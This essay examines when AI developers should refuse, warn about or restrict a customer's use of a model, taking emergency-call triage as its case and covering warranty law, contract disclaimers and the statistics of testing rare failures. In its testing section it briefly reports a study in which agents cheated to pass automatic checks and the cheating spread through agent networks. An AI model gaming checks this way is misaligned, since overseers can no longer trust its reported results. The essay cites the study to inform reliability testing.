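# The duty of AI developers to refuse uses their models are unfit for

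## The problem and the choices open to a developer

A hospital or a police force may buy an AI model and use it for a task the developer never had in mind, and the developer often knows better than the customer where the model fails. When does that knowledge oblige the developer to refuse the customer, and when is it enough to give a warning or limit the use? Lawyers have long argued over versions of this question, about machinery and drugs among other things. It is harder to answer for AI models because one model can serve thousands of purposes, and nobody has tested it for most of them.

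A hypothetical ambulance service has too few dispatchers and a rising number of calls. It wants to buy access to a general-purpose language model that would read the transcript of each emergency call as the caller speaks. The model would sort the calls into three groups: those that need an ambulance now, those that can wait until a crew is free, and those that should go to a nurse. The company that trained the model has tested it on this kind of task. It does well on most calls but rates some real emergencies as minor, and the staff who ran the tests do not fully understand why. The ambulance service has not seen the test results.

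The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it, directly or through others. The deployer, here the ambulance service, is the organisation that uses the model for a particular task. Callers suffer most of the harm when an emergency is missed, but they have signed no contract and may not know that a model is involved.

The case is close to things that already happen. *DispatchMAS* (2025), a paper on AI agents for emergency medical services, cites studies in which language models agreed moderately to strongly with paramedics about triage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes many centres that are only evaluating AI and may never buy it. The 740 emergency communications professionals who answered the survey mostly wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription and translation.

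Seattle has gone further. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that, since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to the city's 911 medical calls and sent dispatchers a pop-up message when it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line. The fire department did not tell callers or the public until the newspaper asked. Callers who go to the nurse line can wait hours for an ambulance. One woman waited more than ten hours in 2022, never got care, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her case predates the live prompts, but it gives an idea of the harm a wrong diversion can do. Unlike the developer in the invented case, Corti sells a specialised product and has worked with Seattle's dispatchers since 2019. The maker of a general-purpose model would usually know far less about the job.

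### Who knows what

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that outsiders mostly lack this information. Developers also receive failure reports from their customers. If two other ambulance services have already complained about missed emergencies, the developer may be the only party that has seen both complaints.

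Deployers can receive very little information about the models they use. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe visiting a 911 centre in Ohio that had begun to use machine translation for emergency text messages. The centre bought the tool from a software company, which relied on Microsoft's cloud service for the translation. Staff had received no evaluation data from the software company, and they told the researchers that Microsoft gave no access to the underlying model or its training data. Even after repeated attempts, Court and colleagues could not establish exactly what kind of model powered the service. They add that people who sell such software do not necessarily understand it themselves, and that engineers easily assume a large company's model "works" because the company has put it on sale.

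The European Union's AI Act narrows this gap only a little. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build products on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes this documentation as high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data, and argues that the accompanying code of practice leaves the gap largely open. The paper is about hiring software, but a company building a call-sorting tool on someone else's model would be in much the same position.

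Developers can also lack the knowledge they need to judge whether a model suits a use. The Ohio tool accepted Arabic only in its formal standard variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It accepted Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. One of the testers, a Nepali speaker, was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A developer could test Nepali translation very thoroughly and never discover this. The 911 centre had not discovered it either, though the people who might have to send the messages knew, as did the social workers who help them. This is one case study, without statistics on real emergencies, but a few observations are enough to establish the mismatch it describes.

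Sometimes the deployer has knowledge that nobody has written down and no developer could supply. Noora Health, whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp, used a language model to identify emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that the clinicians used a decision tree to make this judgment, but that nobody had documented it or given it to the model, which worked from a flat list of danger signs. Noora rebuilt the system so that the model only extracts symptoms and context from the message, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote, and fixed rules decide what counts as an emergency. Across 152,421 queries, the new system had a false alarm rate of 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies, though that count depends on nurses noticing and flagging them.

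A model is fit for a use if it can do a stated task, in its real conditions, with errors rare and mild enough for what is at stake. The developer of the ambulance model knows something about the errors. The service knows the task and the conditions, and it has a much better idea of what happens to a caller whom the model ranks too low. Because the developer knows more than the service about only part of this, it seems fair to expect it to ask some questions before it either sells or refuses. Both sides also lack some information. Beekman found that, after more than two years of live use, Seattle's fire department had no figures to share on whether Corti's software had improved or worsened outcomes for callers.

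### Four choices

The developer can supply the model and do nothing more. Most sales of general-purpose models work this way, and it would be odd to expect more for a use like drafting letters.

The developer can supply the model with a warning that it misses some emergencies, hand over the test results, and let the service decide whether to use it. Where the law requires such a warning, the developer has a duty to warn, which is an obligation to tell the customer or user about known dangers and limits, leaving the choice with them. In the ambulance case, the warning goes to the service rather than to the callers, who are the people in danger. The service may also fail to act on it. In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's city government cautioned the fire department that using AI on 911 medical calls could introduce bias into life-or-death decisions, and recommended, among other steps,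 a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* reports that the recommendations apparently led to almost no action. A supplier's warning might be more effective than a colleague's, because the supplier can refuse to sell the model unless the service acts on the warning.

The developer can also supply the model but restrict its use, through technical limits or through its usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with the model. It could let the ambulance service use the model only to move calls up the queue, confine the model to a non-emergency line, or require a human dispatcher to make every decision. The last is probably the most common choice, but it is weaker than it sounds. Seattle's dispatchers have the final say, as Fire Chief Harold Scoggins confirmed in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must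 be in the loop’* (2026), and the department does not penalise those who ignore the prompts. Still, its medical director credited Corti's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the department later corrected to 32%. The prompts were meant to identify calls for the nurse line, and a Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols, so the increase alone is not evidence of error. But if the medical director is right about the cause, the prompts change what dispatchers do, and a model's mistakes can get past a human who has full authority to reject them.

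Finally, the developer can refuse. A duty to refuse is an obligation not to supply a model for a use, even to a customer who has heard the warning and still wants it. Refusal is usually the safe option for the developer, but its effect on callers depends on what the service does instead. Court and colleagues criticize people for comparing machine translation with no language help at all. They argue that it should be compared with qualified human interpreters, because American law already requires emergency services to provide language access. Likewise, if the service would otherwise hire dispatchers, the model should be compared with trained dispatchers. If callers would otherwise wait on hold, a model that misses some emergencies might still save lives that would be lost if the developer refused. The service might also buy a worse model from someone else.

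### May, pay and must

People who say that a developer "should not have sold" a model may mean that the developer was free to refuse, that it ought to compensate the people who were harmed, or that selling the model was itself forbidden, whatever happened afterwards. People arguing about AI companies regularly switch between these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A developer's freedom to refuse is the easiest point to show. In American law, a private company can generally choose its customers, and it does not have to prove that its model is unfit before it declines. Exceptions include discrimination law, contracts the company has already signed, and some government powers to compel supply. Being free to refuse does not settle whether a developer should.

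Most of the relevant law makes a supplier pay damages after a sale, if harm follows and someone proves the case, but it does not stop the sale itself. If the ambulance service buys the model, the model ranks a heart attack as minor and the caller dies, a court may later ask whether the developer was careless, whether the product was defective, or whether the developer broke a promise about what the model could do.

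Laws that require a developer to refuse are rarer. They usually ban a particular use or set a condition that a product must meet before anyone can sell it, as with many medical devices. The EU's AI Act does both. It prohibits certain uses, and it classes systems that sort emergency calls as high-risk, with requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements fall mainly on the supplier of the finished system, which could be a software company or the ambulance service itself, rather than on the developer of the underlying model.

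A developer that may have to pay damages, but has no duty to refuse, still has strong reasons to consider refusing. If its own tests show that the model misses emergencies, it will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen a missed one, which raises the damages it can expect to pay. Once the expected cost exceeds the value of the contract, or an insurer declines to cover it, the developer refuses for financial reasons rather than out of duty.

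But this pressure is uneven, because it works only when someone discovers the harm and traces it to the model. Callers who do not know that software influenced their call are unlikely to sue over it, and a service that keeps no record of outcomes cannot tell them. A contract can also require the deployer to pay instead of the developer. Worse, a developer afraid of what its tests might show has a motive not to run them.

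Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is vulnerable to the risks of AI and who is responsible for addressing them. On a five-point scale, the experts typically rated users and the affected public 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but rated the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. They rated developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 for responsibility across nearly all of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues treat this mismatch as a problem of incentives. Instruments such as liability or compulsory insurance could make developers bear costs that now fall on others, but for AI these are still "nascent or absent". The survey is some evidence that experts expect a lot of developers, but it does not show that a developer must refuse any given sale, partly because the experts rated broad risks and partly because "responsible"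 in the study combined obligation with capability and causal influence.

So a sale can be legal and unlikely to harm the developer much, and still be wrong to make. Whether this is true of the ambulance sale depends on facts about the model and the service.

### Unfit uses and wrongful uses

If a developer refuses to let an ambulance service use its model to sort emergency calls, it does so because the model would do the job badly, not because the job is wrong. Other refusals are objections to the use itself. A company might decline to help a government track its critics even if, or especially if, the model would do it perfectly. To distinguish the two kinds of refusal, one can imagine that the model never makes a mistake and check whether the objection still applies.

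Some disputes involve both how well a model works and whether it should be used that way at all. In Seattle, part of the worry is that the software could send the wrong people to the nurse line, which better software would fix. Another part is that the city had an AI system listen to people in an emergency without telling them, and even perfect triage would not answer that objection. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that people call 911 "because you have to", so they have no real way to avoid the system.

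A developer has evidence that others lack about whether its model is fit for a use, so a refusal on that ground deserves some deference. Its test results are not much help in judging whether a use is wrong in itself, and a customer or a legislature may reasonably trust its own judgment on that question as much as the developer's. A refusal for unfitness should also be provisional, since the next model may pass the tests that this one failed. Restrictions that narrow the task can often make an unfit use acceptable, but they do much less for a wrongful one.

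### The order of the questions

When a use may be unfit, it helps to take the questions in order, because the early answers change the later ones. The developer first has to find out what the ambulance service wants the model for and whether the service is relying on the developer's judgment. In American sales law, that reliance can create a warranty of fitness, a promise that courts read into a sale when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The developer then has to find out whether the model can do the job through a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how often it fails. If the model falls short, the developer has to decide whether a warning is enough.

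Two features of the ambulance case complicate the answer. Many ambulance services are public bodies, and a company that takes government money for something it knows does not work may face action under the False Claims Act, the US statute that penalises knowingly false claims for government money and lets private whistleblowers sue. The use is also medical, and there is long-established law on makers whose drugs and devices doctors use "off-label", for purposes outside the official approval. Ethics has to deal with whatever these rules leave open. Developers also face the practical problems of how to decline, restrict or withdraw a model without doing new damage, and what to do when a customer refuses to accept their decision, as the Pentagon did with the AI company Anthropic.

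## Establishing the purpose and who relies on whom: the warranty of fitness

If the ambulance service buys the model and it misses emergencies, the service's lawyers would probably look first at the law of sales. Almost every American state has enacted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods, and § 2-315 contains the warranty of fitness. A seller can give this warranty without writing it down or even noticing, so a developer that wants to know its legal position has to find out how the customer plans to use the model.

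### What creates the warranty

The buyer must actually rely on the seller's skill or judgment to choose something suitable, and the seller must have reason to know of that reliance and of the buyer's particular purpose at the time of contracting.

The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes alongside the text, use shoes to explain what "particular" means. People generally buy shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer chose one pair for climbing mountains. The buyer does not have to state the purpose if the circumstances make it obvious. A developer that receives an order from an ambulance service with sample call transcripts attached could hardly deny that it had reason to know the purpose.

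Reliance is often harder to prove. A buyer who insists on a certain brand is not relying on the seller's judgment, so no warranty arises. If the ambulance service picked a model from a public ranking and told the developer to supply it, its claim would be weak. The claim would be much stronger if the developer's sales staff had recommended the model as adequate for emergency calls.

It also matters when the developer learns of the use. A developer that sells a writing assistant and learns two months later that the customer is using it to sort emergency calls has not warranted the assistant for that job. But if the contract is then renewed, the developer arguably makes a new contract knowing about that use.

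The Code has two other warranties of quality. Under § 2-314, a merchant who sells goods of a certain kind warrants that they are merchantable, which mostly means fit for their ordinary purposes. The buyer need not have relied on the seller's advice. Under § 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. "It catches 98% of cardiac arrests" would be an express warranty, while "it's a great triage model" is probably sales talk.

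The federal appeals decision in *Lewis v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (8th Cir. 1971) shows how little a buyer needs to say to get a warranty of fitness. Paul Lewis ran a sawmill in Arkansas and had converted it to hydraulic machinery. He asked Mobil's local dealer for the proper hydraulic fluid. The dealer asked what kind of system he had, and Lewis named only the type of pump. Mobil supplied a mineral oil with no chemical additives. It foamed and overheated, the system broke down within about six months, and the mill went through six more pumps over the next two years. Lewis asked the dealer several times to make sure he was getting the right oil. In April 1967 a Mobil engineer recommended the same oil again. A few weeks later, after another pump failed, the engineer visited the mill, looked at the machinery and recommended an oil with additives instead, after which the trouble stopped.

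Mobil argued that Lewis had not given it enough information. The court replied that Mobil had to get any further information it needed before making a recommendation. Mobil also argued that the mill's system was abnormal. The court found no evidence of this, and added that the whole point of the warranty is that "a seller should not supply a product which is not so suited". The court enforced only payment, though this wording sounds very much like a duty to refuse.

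The two sides also disagreed about testing. Mobil's experts had run standard laboratory tests in which the plain oil did as well as an oil with additives, or better. Lewis's expert answered that the tests used fresh oil, and that plain oil changes chemically once it has been used in a machine. The jury evidently believed Lewis's side. A model that scores well on clean transcripts could similarly fail on calls full of shouting and transcription errors.

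The jury awarded $89,250. The judges agreed that Mobil owed Lewis the profits he lost while using the oil, but they thought the figure was too high and ordered a new trial on the amount. They estimated that roughly $80,000 of it was for lost profits, at a mill that had earned around $8,000 a year before Lewis bought the oil. A seller's liability for the consequences of a failure can be far larger than the price of the product, which is why sellers try to limit it.

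### How sellers avoid paying

Under Section 2-316, a seller can fairly easily exclude the warranty of fitness with a conspicuous written disclaimer, and phrases such as "as is" usually exclude all implied warranties at once. Courts give weight to disclaimers in capital letters. LexBlog describes a software case, *Rottner v. AVG Technologies*, in which the customer lost a merchantability claim under Delaware law because the licence disclaimed that warranty in capitals.

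A buyer who inspects the goods before the contract, or refuses to, also loses any implied warranty against defects that the inspection should have revealed. If the ambulance service ran a two-week trial, it could not complain later about a failure that occurred every day, but it could still complain about one too rare for any reasonable trial to catch. Such rare failures may be the fatal ones when the system handles emergency calls.

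Sellers can also leave the warranty in place and limit the damages. Under § 2-719, courts generally enforce a clause that excludes consequential losses such as lost profits, unless it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Business buyers rarely persuade a court that such a clause is unconscionable.

*The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose* (Brain, 2020) argues for abolishing the fitness warranty because it is much easier to disclaim than an express warranty. Suppose a shop owner tells a diver that a watch stays watertight to 200 feet, and she buys it. The owner has given an express warranty. If she instead tells the owner that she needs a watch for 200 feet, and he recommends the same one, he has given only an implied warranty of fitness. A clause in the small print can remove that warranty, though the diver has been promised the same thing. Brain would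 treat both promises as express warranties.

Abolition would also end a long confusion between ordinary and particular purposes. Some courts allow a fitness claim even when the buyer's purpose is the ordinary one. In an Arkansas case that Brain discusses, a company bought pulpwood trailers to haul pulpwood, and the court held that the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness had merged.

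Brain's argument is persuasive for sales in which the buyer states a need and the seller answers it, but it seems weaker where nobody stated anything. Section 2-315 also protects a buyer whose purpose the seller merely had reason to know, and it is a stretch to say that a seller who worked out what the buyer wanted but said nothing made an express promise. Still, the change would be large for AI developers, because a company whose sales staff heard "we need to catch heart attacks" and recommended a model could no longer rely on its standard disclaimer.

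### When the seller already knew

Letting a seller limit its liability seems worst when the seller knew about the defect, but the seller won anyway in the Supreme Court of Washington's *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a national construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding software in July 1993. In December, it used the program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program allegedly gave the same error message 19 times on the day Mortenson used it for the bid. Mortenson still submitted the bid, won the contract, and then found that its price was about $1.95 million too low.

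After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo surfaced, dated May 1993, about seven weeks before the order. It described a bug that appeared only when four conditions coincided, and concluded that this did "not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had apparently run into the bug, and some had received a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer accepted that someone who reproduced the four conditions closely enough could get Mortenson's error message.

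Timberline's licence limited damages to the licence fee. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, but the court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the software, and that the limit was not unconscionable. The court's reasoning about the bug is thin. It said that unconscionability does not cover "latent defects discovered after the contracting process", and it approved of clauses limiting damages as a way to allocate unknown risks, though Timberline knew of this one. One judge dissented, mainly over whether Mortenson had ever agreed to the licence.

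The decision may not protect a developer that knows its model fails at the customer's intended task, because Timberline thought the bug was obscure and minor, and Mortenson sued for breach of warranty rather than fraud. But the law firm Watt Tieder still cites the decision, in a guide to construction law, as a reason to expect Washington courts to enforce exclusions of consequential damages.

The American Law Institute, a private body that proposes reforms to American law, has suggested a different rule. Under § 3.05(b) of its Principles of the Law of Software Contracts, which its members approved in 2009, anyone who transfers software for money warrants that it contains "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware". Two of the drafters explained these terms in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A defect is material if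 it amounts to a material breach of the agreement. It is hidden if the user would not have found it through testing they did or should have done.

The seller cannot disclaim this warranty. Hillman (2010), who led the drafting, defends this rule in *Contract Law in Context* on the ground that nobody should be able to disclaim what amounts to fraud. An "as is" clause would protect a seller only against defects it did not know about. To avoid liability for known defects, the seller has to disclose them clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand what is wrong. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would probably fail this test if the developer had found that its model underrates strokes.

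Software companies objected strongly. One critic quoted by CBS News worried that customers would sue over bugs the vendor should have found. That worry seems misplaced, since the rule covers only defects the vendor actually knew about. The critic also asked what "material" and "hidden" would mean for software whose early versions are often rough. This objection is more serious, especially for AI, because every large model has known failures, and it is not obvious whether a known error rate is a defect or just how the product performs.

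Courts have mostly not applied the rule. The Principles become law only where a court adopts them, and Gottlieb (2015) reported that no court had yet cited them as authority in a software dispute. Courts do not seem to have relied on them much more since. Hillman argues that § 3.05(b) mostly restates existing duties, and points to *Hill v. Jones* (1986), an Arizona appeals decision that treated silence about a known fact as potentially equal to denying it. If that is right, a buyer in Mortenson's position could sue for fraudulent concealment without the Principles, though it would have to prove more than it would for breach of warranty.

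### Applying the warranty to an AI model

Article 2 covers goods, and it is doubtful whether a hosted model counts as one. When a deal combines goods and services, courts usually ask which was its main purpose, a test that Gottlieb blames for much of the uncertainty about software. Courts have generally treated packaged programs as goods. They have split on custom software, as FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts* records. In *Mortenson*, both sides accepted that Article 2 applied to the licence, so the court did not have to decide whether it did.

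A customer that uses a hosted model never receives a copy. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement grants "a non-exclusive right to access and use the Services", which sounds much more like a subscription to a service than a sale. The parties may not be able to solve this by choosing Article 2 in their contract. The National Academies note that when a technology contract is wholly or mainly for services, it is unclear whether the parties could make that choice in every state. Without Article 2, the ambulance service would depend on the written contract and on whatever duty of care the state's common law attaches to services. The Institute's Principles cover access contracts as well as sales, but this helps only if a court adopts them.

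The warranty in § 2-315 depends on the buyer's particular purpose, so it can cover a general-purpose model bought for something as specific as sorting emergency calls. It is harder to show that the developer had reason to know of that purpose, because many customers sign up online without speaking to anyone or describing their plans. This gives developers an unfortunate reason not to ask. *Lewis* gives them a reason to ask, but a developer that recommends nothing could try to distinguish the case because Mobil had already agreed to recommend an oil.

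A fitness warranty is even harder to establish against a developer when the buyer goes through an intermediary. The warranty normally comes from the buyer's own seller, and the Ohio 911 centre bought from a software company, not from Microsoft. Mobil was bound by what its dealer knew because it never disputed that the dealer represented it, but an independent software company is not usually the developer's agent.

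The position changes if the developer's engineers help to design the use. Suppose they visit the dispatch room, choose the model, write its instructions and set the threshold at which a call goes to the nurse line. They then know the purpose in detail, and the ambulance service is plainly relying on their judgment. The facts would be close to *Lewis*, except that the engineers visited before the sale. But the more work they do, the more the contract looks like one for services, so Article 2 may not apply even where the buyer has the best evidence of reliance. A court might then apply the warranty by analogy, or ask whether the engineers did their work with reasonable care.

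### What developers' contracts promise

The large developers deal with most of this in their standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as in force in November 2026, provide the service "as is" and disclaim fitness for a particular purpose in capital letters. They exclude consequential damages and generally limit liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also make it the customer's responsibility to "evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case". That clause undercuts the reliance a fitness warranty depends on, so it might defeat a claim even if the disclaimer failed.

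OpenAI's 2026 business agreement similarly gives no warranty that the services "will meet customer's requirements or expectations", according to the copy archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google Cloud's terms, from the same archive, disclaim "fitness for a particular use". According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its use restrictions in October 2026 to bar customers from using AI agents for emergency calls. That would make it hard for an ambulance service to say that Google had encouraged it to use an agent for those calls.

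Some contracts promise a little more. Google's terms for American government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, include a 60-day warranty that the product will perform substantially as its written materials describe. The warranty covers only what those materials describe. If they do not mention emergency calls, a model can match them perfectly and still be unfit to handle such calls.

Anthropic's terms apply only as far as the law permits. For most customers outside Europe, the governing law is California's, which does not let a party contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A developer that lied about its test results therefore could not count on the 12-month cap.

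### English law and mis-selling

English courts developed the fitness warranty in the nineteenth century, and the current rule, in section 14(3) of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, favors buyers more than the American one does. The buyer must make the purpose known, expressly or by implication. Courts then presume that the buyer relied on the seller's skill or judgment, unless the seller shows that the buyer did not or that it was unreasonable to do so. The purpose need not be unusual, which avoids the confusion over pulpwood trailers.

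Disclaimers are also weaker in England. SCL's *Warranties, Limitation and Exclusion Clauses Revisited* explains that the Unfair Contract Terms Act makes some exclusion clauses void and others enforceable only if the seller can show they are reasonable. A developer that hid a known failure from an ambulance service would have difficulty showing that its disclaimer was reasonable. But English law also distinguishes goods from services, and if a hosted model is a service, the usual implied term is only that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill.

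A buyer whose contract gives it little protection may do better by suing over what the supplier said before they signed it. In *BSkyB v. EDS* (High Court, 2010), the broadcaster Sky had hired the technology company EDS to build a customer management system for its call centres. EDS had told Sky that it had properly analysed how long the work would take and could have the system running in nine months. The judge found that EDS had done no proper analysis and that the executive responsible knew this. The contract's £30 million cap on damages did not cover fraud, and EDS's new owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million.

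EDS lost the cap on its liability because it made dishonest statements about its analysis and its timetable. Late delivery alone would have left the cap in place. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it told an ambulance service that careful testing had shown its model to be safe for triage when the tests had shown it was unsafe.

Most mis-selling is less blatant. *LLM let you down?*, by lawyers at the international firm CMS, lists telling half-truths about a model's limits, failing to correct a customer's obvious misunderstanding, and recommending uses beyond what the model can do. CMS expects future claims to rest on implied representations, which a supplier conveys without stating outright, but admits that such claims are hard to win. Investors brought one against Credit Suisse over mortgage securities and lost at trial in 2023.

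### Whether to disclose or decline

These rules allow the developer to sell the triage model, but they give it a reason to tell the service what it knows. A service that has read the test results and still wants the model can hardly claim it relied on the developer to protect it from the errors those results describe. Disclosure therefore removes most of the developer's legal risk under the contract, but not the risk of claims by injured callers. If the developer doubts that the service has understood the results, or if its sales staff have already promised too much, declining the sale may be cheaper.

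The developer's easiest course is still to say little and rely on its standard terms. This will often work against a small customer, but a larger buyer can ask for better terms. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) advises health care buyers to consider written warranties, including ones covering a system's capabilities, limitations and risks. An ambulance service, for example, could ask the developer to warrant a maximum rate of missed emergencies. A developer that had seen its own test results would probably refuse, which would alert the service to the risk before the system handled any calls.

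## Testing whether the model can do the job

A developer could safely guarantee the ambulance service a maximum rate of missed emergencies only if a test supported that rate. The testers would first define the task and its worst errors, and set a limit on those errors. They would then run the model in realistic conditions, calculate how high its true error rate could still be given the results, and compare that figure with the limit. They need to set the limit before the test because anyone who has seen the results can choose a limit that the model meets.

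### What counts as a failure

The ambulance model's worst error is to put someone who needs an ambulance now into one of the other two groups. Sending an ambulance to every caller would avoid this error, but the service would soon run out of crews, so the model also needs a limit on false alarms.

Somebody has to establish which test calls needed an ambulance. The easiest source is the dispatchers' past decisions, but a test based on them measures only agreement with dispatchers, and a model that copied their mistakes would get a perfect score. Hospital records are better, but they exist mainly for callers who reached a hospital. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring, where employers mostly see the performance of the people they hired. The paper's example of a well-founded test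 is one for software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, because the disease has visible signs and specialists can grade the same photographs. For emergency calls, the nearest equivalent is probably a panel of clinicians who listen to the recording and find out what happened to the patient.

The tolerable rate depends on what happens without the model. Suppose that 200,000 calls a year need an ambulance, and that an audit finds the dispatchers now miss 0.4% of them, or 800. The service might set the model's limit at half that rate, 0.2%. If callers often wait on hold, it might reasonably accept a higher limit, because waiting also kills people. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows how easily a measure of safety can leave this out. When people make fewer errors than a system does, any measure that counts errors but ignores what is lost by going back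 to people will favour withdrawing the system, however great the loss.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before running the test and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. In a combined score, a low false alarm rate could make up for missed heart attacks.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer tests the model on 1,500 calls that needed an ambulance, and it misses none. Its true miss rate is probably not zero. If the model misses a share *p* of such calls, and each call is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through *n* calls without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the value of *p* at which a clean result would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

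(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,500 calls, *p* is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would show no failures.

When the model does miss some calls, the 3 becomes a larger number: about 4.7 for one miss and 6.3 for two.

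| Test calls that needed an ambulance | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.20% | 400 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 0.42% | 840 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 0.70% | 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 20 |

With no misses, the model just meets the service's limit of 0.2%. With two misses, it has missed 0.13% of the test calls, which is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 0.42%. The developer then can't tell from the test whether the model is fit. The developer could test more calls, or restrict the model to a task where a miss does less harm.

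A test of 1,500 calls can also fail good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would have no misses only about 22% of the time. With 10,000 calls, the developer could allow 12 misses and still show a rate below 0.2%, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time. A service of this size receives 10,000 such calls in less than three weeks, so the main burden is reviewing them, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes a call.

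Very rare failures are much harder to rule out. Showing that the model misses fewer than 1 call in 10,000 takes about 30,000 calls without a miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a far stricter target from aviation, the American regulator's goal of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of flying without such an error.

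Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites them for the number of trials needed to demonstrate very small failure rates.

Adding a second model as a check may not solve the problem. If each model misses 1 call in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same call only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli warned that separately written programs may not fail independently, and the same worry applies to language models that learned from much the same text. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that if the failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately gains nothing over testing the whole system. Where a single error could be catastrophic,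 a developer would therefore need other evidence, such as a hard limit on what the system can do.

### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that the test calls are independent draws from the calls the model will later receive, and that the model stays the same.

A developer can accidentally break the first assumption by replaying 300 recorded calls five times each, which gives 1,500 results but only 300 different calls. If the model gives the same answer every time, a test with no misses only shows that the miss rate is below 1%, which could mean up to 2,000 misses a year instead of 400. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes repeating a task, which shows how consistent the model is on that task, from testing new tasks, which shows how it does across the whole range.

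Errors can also be linked once the model is in use. A fault in the transcription software could make the model misjudge dozens of calls in one night. When several AI agents work together, one agent's bad behaviour can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents on tasks where they could cheat to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer that tested one agent at a time would miss this spread almost entirely.

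The calls may also change. A test on summer calls is weak evidence of how the model will do in a winter with a bad flu season, and results from one city may not hold in another. Even if the mix of calls stays the same, a model can do well overall and badly for a small group. If 15 of the 1,500 test calls came from Nepali speakers and the model missed none of them, its true miss rate for that group could still be 18%. deVadoss calculates that if testers sample calls in proportion to each group's share of callers, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of callers takes a test 100 times as large as that group would need on its own. Testers can use a smaller test if they recruit extra calls from the group, but they have to know in advance which groups to worry about.

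An update to the model can immediately make a test result out of date. deVadoss would tie every claim about a failure rate to a fixed combination of model version, prompts and tools, and give the claim an expiry date. The developer of a hosted model can change the version even when the ambulance service changes nothing. A service that relies on a test result should insist on keeping the tested version, or on enough notice to repeat the test.

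Testers can also mislead themselves by continuing until the results look good, because the usual 95% bound assumes that they fixed the number of calls in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the chance of meeting a type of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. The bound is designed to hold whenever the tester stops. The paper tries the method in 1,000 simulated evaluations using 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset. For the ambulance service, such a bound would usefully supplement the miss rate, because dispatchers can learn to watch for strokes that the model underrates but cannot prepare for a kind of error that nobody has seen.

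### Why benchmark scores do not settle fitness

Developers usually advertise a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A high score on a medical benchmark shows that a model has some medical knowledge, but this is only weak evidence that it could sort emergency calls.

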